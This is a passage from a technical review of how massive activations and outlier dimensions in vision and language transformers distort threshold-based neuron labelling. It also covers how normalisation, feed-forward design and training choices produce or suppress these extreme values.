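Darcet and colleagues found that 2.37% of patches in DINOv2 ViT-g have high norms, which is nearly five times the 0.5% quota. These patches are therefore common enough to capture the threshold, but they can do so only in dimensions where the extra norm appears as positive activations. Such a dimension needs extreme values on only about a fifth of the high-norm patches (0.5/2.37, or 21%) to fill its mask.

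Mingjie Sun and colleagues report fewer than four massive activations per image in the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2, which is not precise enough to show whether outliers capture the top quantile. In CLIP's pool of 257 tokens per image, a dimension's outliers capture it if they average at least 1.3 per image. An average of one would leave room for some ordinary patches, but two would fill the quantile.

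In the remaining dimensions, the effect depends on whether the analyst reads the unit before or after normalisation. High-norm patches may have ordinary values in the raw residual stream, but normalisation shrinks those values towards zero. The patches then drop out of the upper tail, and the active share among the other patches rises from 0.5% to at most 0.51%. The threshold hardly changes, but the unit can no longer detect a concept located on a high-norm patch.

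Network Dissection's interpolation step makes isolated outliers harder to deal with, because T comes from the coarse grid but applies to the stretched map. Take one patch with a large value s, surrounded by patches with values near zero. Bilinear interpolation turns it into a tent, whose height at horizontal distance u and vertical distance v from the patch centre, both measured in patch widths, is

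s (1 − u)(1 − v).

The tent reaches to the centres of the neighbouring patches, so its base covers the area of four patches. If s is 20 times T, the part above T covers 3.2 patches, and the outliers' share of the mask can be much larger than ρ/α. For example, if outliers are 0.1% of all grid points and 20% of the selected ones, they cover 0.32% of the image after interpolation. The ordinary selected regions cover about 0.4% if they keep their size, so outliers make up 44% of the mask.

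Capture has the opposite effect and shrinks the mask to small spots. T now lies among the outliers. If T is 90% of a patch's value, only the tip of the tent exceeds it, covering an area of 0.02 patches.

### How contamination lowers the score

La Rosa and Gilpin rewrite IoU so that its maximum is easy to find. The numerator is still the overlap between mask and concept, and the denominator is the size of the mask plus the size of the part of the concept outside the mask.

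Suppose that ρ < α, that a concept covers a share f of all positions, and that no outlier falls on it. At best, every ordinary position in the mask falls on the concept, which makes the overlap α − ρ. If f is at least that large, the mask misses f − (α − ρ) of the concept, and the denominator is α + f − (α − ρ) = f + ρ. The highest possible score is therefore

IoU_max = (α − ρ) / (f + ρ).

For a concept that covers a fraction f = 2% of positions, this ceiling is 0.25 without outliers. It falls to 0.19 when the outlier share ρ is 0.1%, and to 0.11 when ρ is 0.25%. At about 0.40% it reaches the cut-off of 0.04, so even a perfect detector would go unlabelled. More widespread concepts reach the cut-off at a much smaller outlier share. If f is 10%, a perfect detector fails once ρ exceeds 0.096%. If f is smaller than α − ρ, the ceiling is f/α, and adding a few outliers does not change it, because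 they only replace ordinary positions outside the concept.

Real units are not perfect detectors. Lamps covered 0.8% of all locations, and 40% of the lamp unit's active locations were on lamps. The table applies the same percentages to tokens. Its assumptions are that 40% of the ordinary tokens in the mask still fall on the concept as the threshold rises, and that each text has one spike, which never falls on the concept.

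| Tokens per text | Outlier share ρ | Outliers in the mask | Threshold | IoU for "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spikes | 0 | 0% | 5.30 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 0.024% | 4.9% | 5.35 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 0.098% | 20% | 5.51 | 0.14 |
| 512 | 0.20% | 39% | 5.79 | 0.10 |
| 256 | 0.39% | 78% | 6.81 | 0.035 |
| 200 or fewer | 0.5% or more | 100% | At the spikes | 0 |

The unit loses its label before the outliers fill the top quantile. At 256 tokens it is still active on lamps far more often than expected by chance, but its score is below the cut-off.

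A score of 0.18 is also unusually good. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* reports a mean IoU of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.03, for Network Dissection labels in the last layer of ResNet-18. When the concept is much more common than the 0.5% quota, contamination multiplies the score by roughly 1 − ρ/α. A unit that starts at 0.05 therefore falls below 0.04 when outliers make up more than a fifth of its mask. This happens when each text has one spike and is shorter than about 1,000 tokens. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, so a transformer's scores could be higher or lower.

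When the outliers fall outside all the candidate concepts, contamination mostly lowers every score together and leaves the best label in place. But if the list contains a concept that describes the outliers, that concept can itself pass the cut-off. For the concept "first token of a text", f equals ρ and the IoU is ρ/α, which is 0.049 at 4,096 tokens and passes the cut-off up to 5,000 tokens. The label would be accurate, but annotators of words and meanings are unlikely to have included it.

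### How a false label can pass

When outliers determine the threshold, the unit usually gets a low score, because the outliers are unlikely to match any concept well. A mask placed at random has an expected IoU that is always below α (0.005), which is too low to pass. The unit gets a false label only if its outliers happen to cluster on something the annotators marked.

High-norm patches could meet this condition because they often lie in uniform background. Assume that half of a unit's selected patches fall on sky and that sky covers 5% of all pixels. Neither number is a measurement. The overlap is 0.25% of the pool, and the IoU is

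0.0025 / (0.005 + 0.05 − 0.0025) = 0.048.

The unit now counts as a sky detector, even though half of its mask lies outside the sky and it is inactive on 95% of the sky. Any other dimension that is large on the same patches may get the same label, so a group of units with nearly identical masks is a warning sign.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If p is the fraction of the mask that falls on the concept, the label passes when

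p > 0.0385 (1 + f/α).

If sky covers 5% of the pixels, more than 42% of a unit's top 0.5% of pixels must fall on sky for the IoU to exceed 0.04. If sky covers 9%, that share must exceed 73%, and a share of 50% gives an IoU of 0.027. For a background concept that covers 1%, the share must exceed 12%.

The example also treats every selected patch as a full square. With Network Dissection's bilinear interpolation and outliers of similar size, the mask would shrink to the specks described above, too small for the sky label to apply. Enlarging each patch as a block, without smoothing between neighbours, keeps the squares and makes false labels more likely.

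The same calculation works for text. Suppose LLaMA2-7B processes texts of 400 tokens, and a dimension spikes positively on the first token and the first full stop of each one. The outlier share is exactly 0.5%, and half of the mask is full stops. If full stops make up 5% of all tokens, the IoU is again 0.048. The analyst would label the unit "full stop", although it spikes on only one of the 20 full stops in each text.

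### Negative outliers and absolute values

An upper-tail threshold T does not select negative massive activations, such as one of the two largest in LLaMA2-7B and both of the two largest in LLaMA2-13B. Because they rank at the bottom, they raise the share of ordinary values above T from α to α/(1 − ρ). One negative spike in 4,096 tokens raises it from 0.5% to 0.5001%, so the label is safe at any realistic text length.

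A threshold on absolute values removes this protection, because every large value then ranks at the top, whatever its sign. The capture condition therefore applies to both dimensions in both models. The critical length is still 200 tokens for one spike per text.

Neuron studies often use absolute values because many units can fall below zero. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) uses them for feed-forward neurons because smooth activation functions such as GELU give no clear definition of "active". *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) treats each component of the hidden state as a neuron and gives absolute activation as an example of a score for ranking neurons by importance. If that score is averaged over 4,096 tokens, a single value of −1,507 adds 0.37 to the dimension's average. The median magnitude in LLaMA2-7B is 0.2, so one token can move the dimension well up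 the ranking.

A threshold can also select positions from the lowest activations upwards. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* does this too, and obtains a different mix of label categories than it does from the highest activations. In a transformer, negative outliers would capture a lower-tail mask under the same condition that lets positive outliers capture an upper-tail one, while positive outliers would leave the lower-tail mask almost unchanged.

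### Rules based on the maximum, mean or standard deviation

Other threshold rules depend on the size of an outlier as well as its rank. The next table compares them on a text of 4,096 tokens with one spike of 2,557, assuming the other values are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.6 at three ordinary positions in LLaMA2-7B.

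| Rule | Threshold with the spike | Ordinary tokens selected with the spike | Ordinary tokens selected without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% of the unit's values | 1.3 | About 19 | About 20 |
| 20% of the maximum | 511 | 0 | About 1,000 |
| 50% of the maximum | 1,279 | 0 | About 150 |
| 80% of the maximum | 2,046 | 0 | About 9 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 120 | 0 | About 6 |

The quantile loses one ordinary token to the spike. The other rules lose all of them, and the label depends on a single token.

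Rules based on the maximum are the most fragile, since one spike anywhere in the data set can raise the threshold. For a neuron in an image classifier, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* reports a maximum of 10.90, so a threshold at 80% of the maximum is 8.72. If one additional image produced a value of 2,557, the threshold would rise to 2,046 and every image that had passed before would fail.

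Trying several percentages doesn't solve this problem. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measures how often neurons respond to images that lack the labelled concept. For "building", 43% of such images from Google activate the associated neurons at all, 12% activate them above the 20% threshold, and 0.2% above the 60% threshold. This decline helps an analyst choose a threshold that excludes weak, unrelated responses. If these percentages refer to each neuron's maximum, a unit with one huge spike would show no gradual decline, because thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60% would all select the same token.

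The threshold of 120 for the mean-based rule follows from a general formula. If ordinary values are negligible and all outliers equal s, the mean is ρs and the standard deviation is s√(ρ(1 − ρ)). The threshold is then

T = s [ρ + 3√(ρ(1 − ρ))].

For one spike in 4,096 tokens, the mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 40. The threshold T falls below 5 only if the spike occurs less than once in about two million tokens. T reaches the spike's value s when the spike's frequency ρ is 10%. With one spike per sentence and sentences of ten tokens or fewer, the spike would therefore not exceed T, and the unit would have no active positions.

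Some measures express activation as a distance from the unit's own mean. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each neuron. In its worked example, the most activated neuron has a value of −1 and a past mean of 3, so large deviations count in both directions. On a unit with one dominant spike per n tokens, the spike is √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, whatever its sign or size, which is 64 at 4,096 tokens. The spike also moves an ordinary token with a value of 1.5 from three standard deviations above the mean to about 0.02.

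Reading the unit after normalisation helps the mean-based rule considerably. RMSNorm limits each entry's magnitude to √d, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B. If two entries of 2,557 and −1,507 dominate a token's vector, the larger one becomes about 55. Suppose the dimension's ordinary values have a standard deviation of 1 after normalisation. One spike in 4,096 tokens then raises the mean-plus-three threshold from 3 to about 4, and some ordinary tokens still pass. The 20% rule improves less, because its threshold of 11 is still far above ordinary values. Normalisation does not help the quantile rule here, because the spike ranks highest either way.

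Clustering the activations does not avoid the problem either. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* replaces the single threshold with five ranges found by K-means, which minimises the total squared distance between values and their cluster's centre. The method works on convolutional networks, but its behaviour on a spiking dimension is easy to predict. For example, 100 texts of 4,096 tokens contain 100 first tokens and 409,500 ordinary ones. If the first-token values are normally distributed with a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, as in LLaMA2-7B, their squared distances add up to about 2.0 million when they share one cluster of their own. The ordinary tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.5, add only about 0.1 million. The best solution therefore uses four of the five clusters for the first tokens and puts all the ordinary tokens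 in the fifth.

That fifth cluster could still get a high score. In the ResNet-18 results, the cluster with the lowest activations has the highest mean IoU, 0.27, but 93% of the units examined have an uninformative label for that cluster, such as "black or blue or grey". Units in untrained networks get the same sort of label.

### One threshold for a whole layer

With a single quantile for a whole layer, massive activations are almost irrelevant. In LLaMA2-7B, a 4,096-token text produces 16.8 million values per layer, of which up to four are massive activations. A 0.5% quota holds about 84,000 values, so those four fill about 0.005% of it.

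Outlier dimensions matter much more. The ten in LLaMA2-7B are 0.24% of its 4,096 dimensions, but they can fill 49% of the quota if their values are large on every token and are either positive or measured by absolute value. Under the same conditions, 25 of the 5,120 dimensions in LLaMA2-13B can fill 98%. That would leave 2% for the other 5,095 dimensions, many of which might have no active positions.

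These are upper limits. The criterion for outlier dimensions requires large values on at least 6% of tokens, and at that minimum they would fill 3% of the quota in the smaller model and 6% in the larger. One measurement suggests that LLaMA2-7B is near the upper limit. In a hidden state of about 40,000 values, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that the hundredth-largest magnitude was 10.6, while the threshold for the top 1%, roughly the 400th-largest, was 1.1. Ten dimensions that are always large would produce about 100 large values in a text of ten tokens. The match could be a coincidence, since the measurement doesn't identify the dimensions.

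Selecting a fixed number of units per layer has a similar weakness. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) pools neuron activations over the tokens of a model's response and selects the neurons with the five highest values in each layer. Pooling only over the response excludes any spike on the first token of the prompt. But if an analyst applied this rule to the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, the ten outlier dimensions could easily take all five places for every question.

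The speech study on property neurons ranks the neurons separately for each short frame of audio and counts the top 1% as active, so a spike in one frame can affect only that frame's ranking. Dimensions that are large in every frame remain a problem. Ten such dimensions in a layer of 4,096 units would take ten of the 41 places in every frame, but they would be easy to recognise because they would be active equally often for every speech sound.

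## How normalisation and feed-forward weights produce the extreme values

A unit's outlier share depends on which tokens spike and in which dimensions. In trained language models, the weights of one or two early feed-forward blocks largely determine both. The normalisation step before each later block then changes the values of all other units on those tokens.

### Rise, plateau and fall

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tracked the three largest magnitudes in the residual stream through a range of Llama and Qwen models and found the same pattern in each. At first, the tokens that will later spike look like any others. Then one or two early "step-up" blocks add extreme values to a few of their dimensions. Because the residual stream is additive, the spike persists through the middle blocks, which add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those dimensions. Near the end, "step-down" blocks cancel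 the spike by adding values of about its size with the opposite sign.

Feed-forward blocks write the spike, at block 4 of 64 in LLaMA2-7B, block 8 of 80 in LLaMA2-13B, and block 14 in both Qwen3 models. Its removal varies more between models: four blocks together remove it in Qwen2.5 14B, while in Qwen3 14B a single attention block, the second-to-last block in the network, removes it.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the first token's massive activations in Qwen3-4B return in the last two layers after disappearing, but they don't explain why. An analyst therefore can't assume that the last layers are free of spikes.

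### A block that squares its input

The feed-forward block in these models multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so its output can grow with the square of the input's magnitude. For an input h, the value of neuron i is SiLU(g_i·h) × (u_i·h), where g_i and u_i are the neuron's rows of W_gate and W_up. SiLU barely changes large positive numbers (SiLU(5) is 4.97) but brings large negative ones close to zero (SiLU(−5) is −0.03).

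Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared SiLU's inputs and outputs in the step-up and step-down blocks of LLaMA2-7B, using 1,024 sentences. On spike tokens, the vector of neuron values kept nearly the same direction and length. They therefore replace SiLU(z) with z, which is the near-identity assumption. The block's output in residual-stream dimension k is then

F(h)_k ≈ Σ_i W_down[k,i] (g_i·h)(u_i·h) = hᵀ S_k h,

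where S_k is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Before making the matrix symmetric, they measured its size for every dimension and every feed-forward block of LLaMA2-7B. It is exceptionally large only for the spiking dimensions, and only in the step-up and step-down blocks.

For those dimensions, one eigenvalue λ_k of S_k far exceeds the rest. This means that the output depends almost entirely on how far the input points in one direction, s:

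F(h)_k ≈ λ_k (s·h)² = λ_k d cos²θ.

Here θ is the angle between s and h, and the last step follows because h has length √d after RMSNorm. The printed formula has √d and an unsquared cosine, apparently by mistake. Shangwen Sun and colleagues call such a block a directional quadratic amplifier.

A rough calculation shows how selective this is. With d = 4,096, a perfectly aligned token gets a value of 2,557 in a dimension if λ_k = 0.62. With the same λ_k, a token with a cosine of 0.5 gets 639. A token whose vector points in a random direction gets 0.62 on average, about the size of an ordinary value, because its squared cosine averages 1/4,096.

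The spiking dimensions share nearly the same direction s, but each has its own eigenvalue λ_k, so they spike on the same tokens and in fixed proportions. Each spike also has the same sign as its λ_k, because λ_k multiplies a square, which is never negative. On this account, the two eigenvalues in LLaMA2-7B have opposite signs, and their magnitudes differ by a factor of about 1.7.

The responsible neurons can also be identified from the weights. For spiking dimensions, W_down has unusually large entries for certain neurons, and the gate and up rows of those neurons are almost parallel. The spike thus passes through a few feed-forward neurons before reaching the residual stream. This fits An and colleagues' finding of extreme neuron values in a few early and late layers. An analyst who labels neurons in a step-up block will encounter the same outliers.

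This explains how these particular models produce spikes, but there are other ways to produce them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues also trained models with simpler feed-forward blocks, and those models still produced spikes.

### Why the first token sets it off

Because the first token attends only to itself, the attention block applies the same linear map to that token's vector in every text. A later token gets a mixture of values that changes with its context. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that the fixed map turns the first token's vector towards s, and that the step-up block amplifies it.

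They give a similar explanation for delimiters. The embeddings of full stops and line breaks are nearly parallel to the learned scales of the early RMSNorm steps, so their normalised vectors are unusually long. In many early attention heads, a delimiter then attends mostly to itself, much as a first token does.

The argument has two gaps. First, a fixed map explains why the rest of the text has no influence, but not why nearly all 32,000 vocabulary items of LLaMA2-7B end up close to one direction. That would require the map to stretch one direction far more than the others, and the embeddings to share a component along it. The vocabulary probe shows that the tokens spike, but not that the map stretches one direction in this way. Second, under the explanation for delimiters, full stops attend to themselves whatever comes before them, so all of them should spike, but in LLaMA2-7B only the first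 one does.

A test in speech recognition supports the idea that the direction of a token's vector triggers massive activations. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, studied speech models built on Llama-3.2-3B. In these models, massive activations occur on the start-of-text marker and on some later tokens with little meaning, such as the markers around the audio and video input. When the researchers turned the vectors of two of these later tokens to point the same way as the nearest ordinary token's, without changing their length, the massive activations vanished. When they turned an ordinary token's vector to match the direction of the start-of-text marker's, massive activations appeared on that token.

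Anand and colleagues also traced the spikes to the feed-forward block of layer 2. For a fixed set of neurons there, the gate input g_i·h is large and positive on spike tokens and negative on the others. SiLU passes the large positive inputs and mostly blocks the negative ones, and multiplying by u_i·h amplifies the result. Because the test turned the whole vector, it can't show whether the trigger depends on many coordinates or just one.

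### A direction or a single channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a spike depends on one input dimension, which they call the gating channel. They first tested the assumption that SiLU barely changes its input, by comparing SiLU's input and output on first tokens in six models. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. The table gives both measures for each model, along with the model's gating channel and the sign that channel needs for a spike.

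| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths | Gating channel | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 | Positive |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 | Positive |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 | Positive |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | Negative |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 | Negative |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 | Negative |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption that SiLU's output resembles its input is approximately true only in LLaMA2-7B. They state no cut-off, and the DeepSeek model comes close. But in QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the output barely resembles the input, so the simplified formula can't be right for those models as it stands.

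This does less damage to the quadratic account than it seems to. A cosine similarity that low means that many neurons have strongly negative gate inputs, which SiLU nearly erases. The remaining neurons still multiply two quantities that depend on the input. In fact, Mao and colleagues derive a square as well. If x is the value of one input channel i and x becomes very large, the output approaches

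x² Σ_j α_j w_j,

where w_j is the column of W_down for neuron j, scaled to length 1. The coefficient α_j is W_gate[j,i] × W_up[j,i] times the column's original length if W_gate[j,i] is positive, and zero otherwise. Shangwen Sun and colleagues, for their part, worked out the near-identity version for LLaMA2-7B and expected the details to differ elsewhere. What remains in dispute is whether the trigger is a direction or one coordinate.

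The main evidence for a single coordinate comes from LLaMA-3.2-1B, whose residual stream has width 2,048. Mao and colleagues fed it sequences of five randomly chosen tokens, without a start-of-text marker, and examined the feed-forward block of the second layer. In one sequence, the first token was a Czech word. Its normalised input to the block was 8.8 in channel 894 and below 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. Only the first token's output contained massive activations, which reach about 400 in this model.

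They then tested the block alone by filling its input with random numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution and swapping the largest number into a chosen channel. The output showed massive activations when that channel was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. Distributions with larger maximums gave larger spikes, from about 40 to about 400. Since the inputs were random, the block evidently doesn't need meaningful content to produce a spike.

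Mao and colleagues computed the coefficients α_j for all 2,048 input channels, not just channel 894 and the two comparison channels. For channel 894, neuron 1417 alone accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients, the highest concentration of any channel. This neuron's column of W_down has the same pattern as the massive activations. In the other five models, two or three neurons share this role.

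One of their experiments suggests that the channel is not the only thing that triggers the spike. They ran ten natural sentences through LLaMA-3.2-1B and set channel 894 of the first token to various values. The first token normally receives 89% of the attention in the next layer. Its share stayed the same at every setting from −2.5 upwards, including zero, and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. Ordinary tokens also have values near zero in this channel, but they don't spike. Either other coordinates of the first token also help to trigger the spike, or the first token can attract attention without a spike.

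A direction that lies mostly along one axis would fit both sets of results. A large value in the gating channel would then be enough to cause a spike, but smaller contributions from many other coordinates could still affect it.

The gating channel creates its own labelling problem. In LLaMA2-7B it is dimension 310, while the massive activations occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533. A value of around 9 is far too small to count as a massive activation by any definition, but it can still be the highest value that the unit takes. An analyst who labels a positive gating channel using its values at the input to the step-up block may therefore get a mask of mostly first tokens. In the three models with a negative gating channel, an upper-tail threshold would miss those tokens.

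### The share of the learned scales

The learned scales of RMSNorm let normalised token vectors differ in length, and Shi and colleagues found that this contributes to the spike. In Qwen3-4B, the normalised vectors entering the feed-forward block are about equally long for all tokens until layer 7. There, the first token's vector becomes much longer, with more of its squared length in the dimensions with the largest learned scales. The feed-forward block then amplifies it, and the first token leaves the layer with values several hundred times larger than in the previous layer. The spike begins at the same layer for inputs of about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens, across question answering, mathematics, logic and open-ended text.

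This is largely compatible with the other two accounts. Shangwen Sun and colleagues fold the learned scales into the next weight matrix, so s and λ_k include their effect. Mao and colleagues measure the value of 8.8 after applying the scales.

Shi and colleagues also removed the parts of layer 7 one at a time. Without the normalisation step before the feed-forward block, the spike remained but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, elevated values still appeared in the middle layers but then faded. So a lasting spike requires the feed-forward block, but other blocks can evidently produce a weaker one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single layer explains everything.

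The studies don't always agree on where the spike starts. They agree for Qwen3 8B, where Shi and colleagues place the start at layer 7, which contains block 14, the location given by Shangwen Sun and colleagues. But Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, while Mao and colleagues find it in the second layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Shi and colleagues locate the start by tracking the length of the whole vector, whereas Mao and colleagues look for a single output value above 100. An analyst who wants to read units before the spike should check where it starts in the model they are studying.

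### What normalisation does to the rest of the token

Before the learned scales apply, RMSNorm rescales every token of LLaMA2-7B to length 64, which is also the limit for any single entry. The two largest massive activations that Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured in this model, 2,557 and −1,507 on average, both lie on the first token. The length of its vector is then about

√(2,557² + 1,507²) = 2,968.

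The other 4,094 entries add almost nothing to this. RMSNorm divides each entry by 2,968/64, or 46.4.

For comparison, suppose an ordinary token's entries have a root mean square of 0.5, so RMSNorm doubles them. The last row of the table shows an invented unit whose value is usually negative.

| Unit | Ordinary token, before | Ordinary token, after | First token, before | First token, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
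| Positive spiking dimension | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2,557 | 55 |
| Negative spiking dimension | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1,507 | −32 |
| Ordinary dimension | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Usually negative dimension | −3 | −6 | −3 | −0.06 |

A value of 55 still ranks far above the unit's ordinary values, so a per-unit quantile threshold selects it as before. Each learned scale multiplies one unit by the same number on every token, so a positive scale preserves the ranking of the unit's values. A negative scale reverses the ranking, so it would turn the −32 into a positive outlier that an upper-tail threshold selects.

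Normalisation also makes different spike tokens nearly identical. In the hidden state that Mingjie Sun and colleagues list, the four largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the last two belong to a full stop, as their ratio suggests, RMSNorm turns the first token's pair into 55.1 and 32.5 and the full stop's pair into 55.0 and 32.7. A threshold at 80% of the maximum therefore selects only the first token before normalisation but both tokens after it. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the cosine similarity between the whole vectors of spike tokens approaches 1 after the step-up block, so the next block receives nearly the same input for each of them.

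### How a unit reaches its upper tail by shrinking

In the table, the usually negative dimension is −3 on both tokens before normalisation. Afterwards it is −6 on one token and almost zero on the other, only because two other dimensions spiked on that second token.

Normalisation can put spike tokens into a unit's mask by shrinking their negative values towards zero. Suppose the unit's values on ordinary tokens follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1 before normalisation, and a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2 afterwards. Without spike tokens, the top 0.5% begins at −0.42 before normalisation and at −0.85 afterwards. The first token's raw value of −3 is average, so the raw mask excludes it. Its normalised value of −0.06 is above the threshold, so the normalised mask includes it. In texts of 512 tokens with one spike each, first tokens would make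 up 39% of the normalised mask, the same share as in a dimension that does spike.

Spike tokens generally enter the top 0.5% when a unit is above zero on fewer than 0.5% of positions. Outlier dimensions that stay negative on most tokens are the most likely to meet this condition. LLaMA2-7B has ten outlier dimensions, but we can't tell from that count how many are negative. The affected units would all have the same spike tokens in their masks, so unrelated units could appear to detect the same concept.

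Units that are usually positive have the opposite problem, because spike tokens move from their upper tail to their lower one. If such a unit responds to full stops, its mask will leave out the full stop that spikes. A threshold on absolute values avoids the false entries, because values near zero then rank at the bottom, but it also loses any real response on a spike token.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, leads to the same result. It adds the same offset β_j to the unit on every token. This moves a spike token's value from near zero to near β_j but doesn't change the order of the tokens. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the token's entries, but in the example the mean is only 0.26, which is negligible after division by 46.4.

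The effect extends to feed-forward neurons in the middle layers, which receive nearly the same input on every spike token. Again ignoring the learned scales, each neuron's gate input on these tokens is close to 55 times its gate weight for the positive spiking dimension minus 32 times its gate weight for the negative one. Its up input is also nearly constant across spike tokens, so the neuron's value is too. If the weights were random, this value would fall in the top 0.5% of the neuron's own values for about one neuron in 200, or 55 neurons in a layer of 11,008. The mask of each of these neurons would contain nearly all the spike tokens. Trained weights are not random, so the real number of such neurons could be much lower or higher.

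## Training experiments that make the outliers appear or vanish

A finished model's weights show how a spike arises. To find out whether the model could work without it, researchers train several models that differ in one design choice. Shangwen Sun and colleagues did this with 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models. Some changes that barely affected model quality made the largest activation forty times smaller, and another made it ten times larger.

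The models were trained on DCLM, an open collection of training text. The stated budget is 100 billion tokens, but the training settings list 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, or only 10 billion, so the actual length of training is unclear. The table gives three measurements for a selection of the runs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which one position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. Each setting has one figure per measurement, with no spread over repeated runs, so small differences may be noise.

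| Change from the baseline | Largest activation | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 3,818 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Sandwich norm | 520 | 9.8 | 44.7% |
| Sandwich norm with query-key norm | 92 | 10.0 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 10.0 | 61.0% |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 | 33.8% |
| Twice the training tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 | 63.3% |
| Feed-forward block with GELU | 3,369 | 10.1 | 69.3% |
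| Feed-forward block with one linear layer | 688 | 12.5 | 58.9% |
| Attention blocks only | 637 | 10.8 | 73.9% |
| Context-dependent gate per head | 186 | 10.1 | 6.4% |
| Context-dependent gate per channel | 202 | 10.0 | 4.5% |
| Fixed gate per head | 1,884 | 10.1 | 41.3% |
| Loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 38,470 | 10.1 | 13.0% |

### Normalisation, feed-forward design and weight decay

The baseline uses pre-norm, as most current language models do. Pre-norm normalises each block's input but not its output, so a block can add a value of any size to the residual stream. Sandwich norm also applies RMSNorm to the block's output. In a stream of width 4,096, this limits each entry of the output to a magnitude of 64 before any learned scale. A spike of 520 therefore requires contributions from at least nine blocks, or learned scales well above 1.

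The query-key variant keeps the output normalisation but normalises a block's input only for the queries and keys. Shangwen Sun and colleagues take the drop to 92 as confirmation that the spikes mainly serve to influence queries and keys. Training may instead suppress spikes because the attention values now come from the unnormalised stream, so a large spike would pass straight into them.

DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with the function tanh(αx), which acts on each entry separately, so a spike in one dimension can't shrink the token's other entries. This may matter more for labelling than the reduction in the spike itself. If its scales are positive, DynamicTanh also preserves the ranking of a unit's values, as batch normalisation does. A threshold set at a quantile of each unit's values would therefore select the same positions before and after it, except where large values become tied.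 This conclusion comes from the formula, not from a labelling test.

The feed-forward runs show that the amplifier in the step-up blocks produces spikes efficiently but isn't necessary for them. A simpler two-layer block with GELU produces almost as large a spike. With a single linear layer or only attention blocks, the values build up gradually and stay below 700. These two models also predict text less well, so they aren't evidence that a model can have smaller spikes and still predict text equally well.

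Removing weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, more than triples the largest activation and makes the perplexity a little worse. Smaller attention heads reduce the spike. With the same total attention width, 32 heads of 128 dimensions give a spike of 3,818, while 512 heads of 8 dimensions give a spike of 1,205 and a perplexity of 10.7.

### Gates and the range of the training loss

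The attention weights of a head must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to place its weight somewhere. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. A gate offers a more direct way to turn a head's output down. If Y is the output and X is the current token's normalised vector, the gated output is

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where W is a learned matrix and the sigmoid function σ gives numbers between 0 and 1.

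With one such gate per head, the sink ratio in the 7B model drops to 6.4% and the largest activation to 186. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tried gates that can't respond to the context, either fixed or dependent only on the token's position or original embedding. These left much higher sink ratios, from 31% to 44%. The researchers say these gates fail to suppress spikes, although the largest activations, 1,755 to 1,966, are about half the baseline's.

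Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, had already found the effect in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for any token. They trained variants of it on 400 billion tokens and averaged the largest activation magnitude across layers, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those above. Adding a gate for each channel of the attention output cut this average from 1,053 to 94 and perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. A gate for each head did nearly as well (98 and 5.79) with only 1.6 million extra parameters. Extra capacity is unlikely to explain the improvement in perplexity, because adding 400 million parameters of feed-forward experts lowered it only to 5.96.

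Qiu and colleagues also put a gate on the attention values before the head averages them. The average largest activation fell to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention, compared with 47% without a gate. Strong attention sinks can therefore exist without very large activations.

Sinks can also become less common while spikes grow. In one run, Shangwen Sun and colleagues counted prediction errors only from position 1,024 onwards, so training didn't reward good predictions from a short context. The sink ratio fell to 13%, but the largest activation rose to 38,470, about 200 times the value in the model with a gate per head. Both models have a perplexity of 10.1. The researchers explain sinks as a way for heads to concentrate on nearby words, but this doesn't explain why the spikes became ten times larger.

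### The optimiser and outlier dimensions

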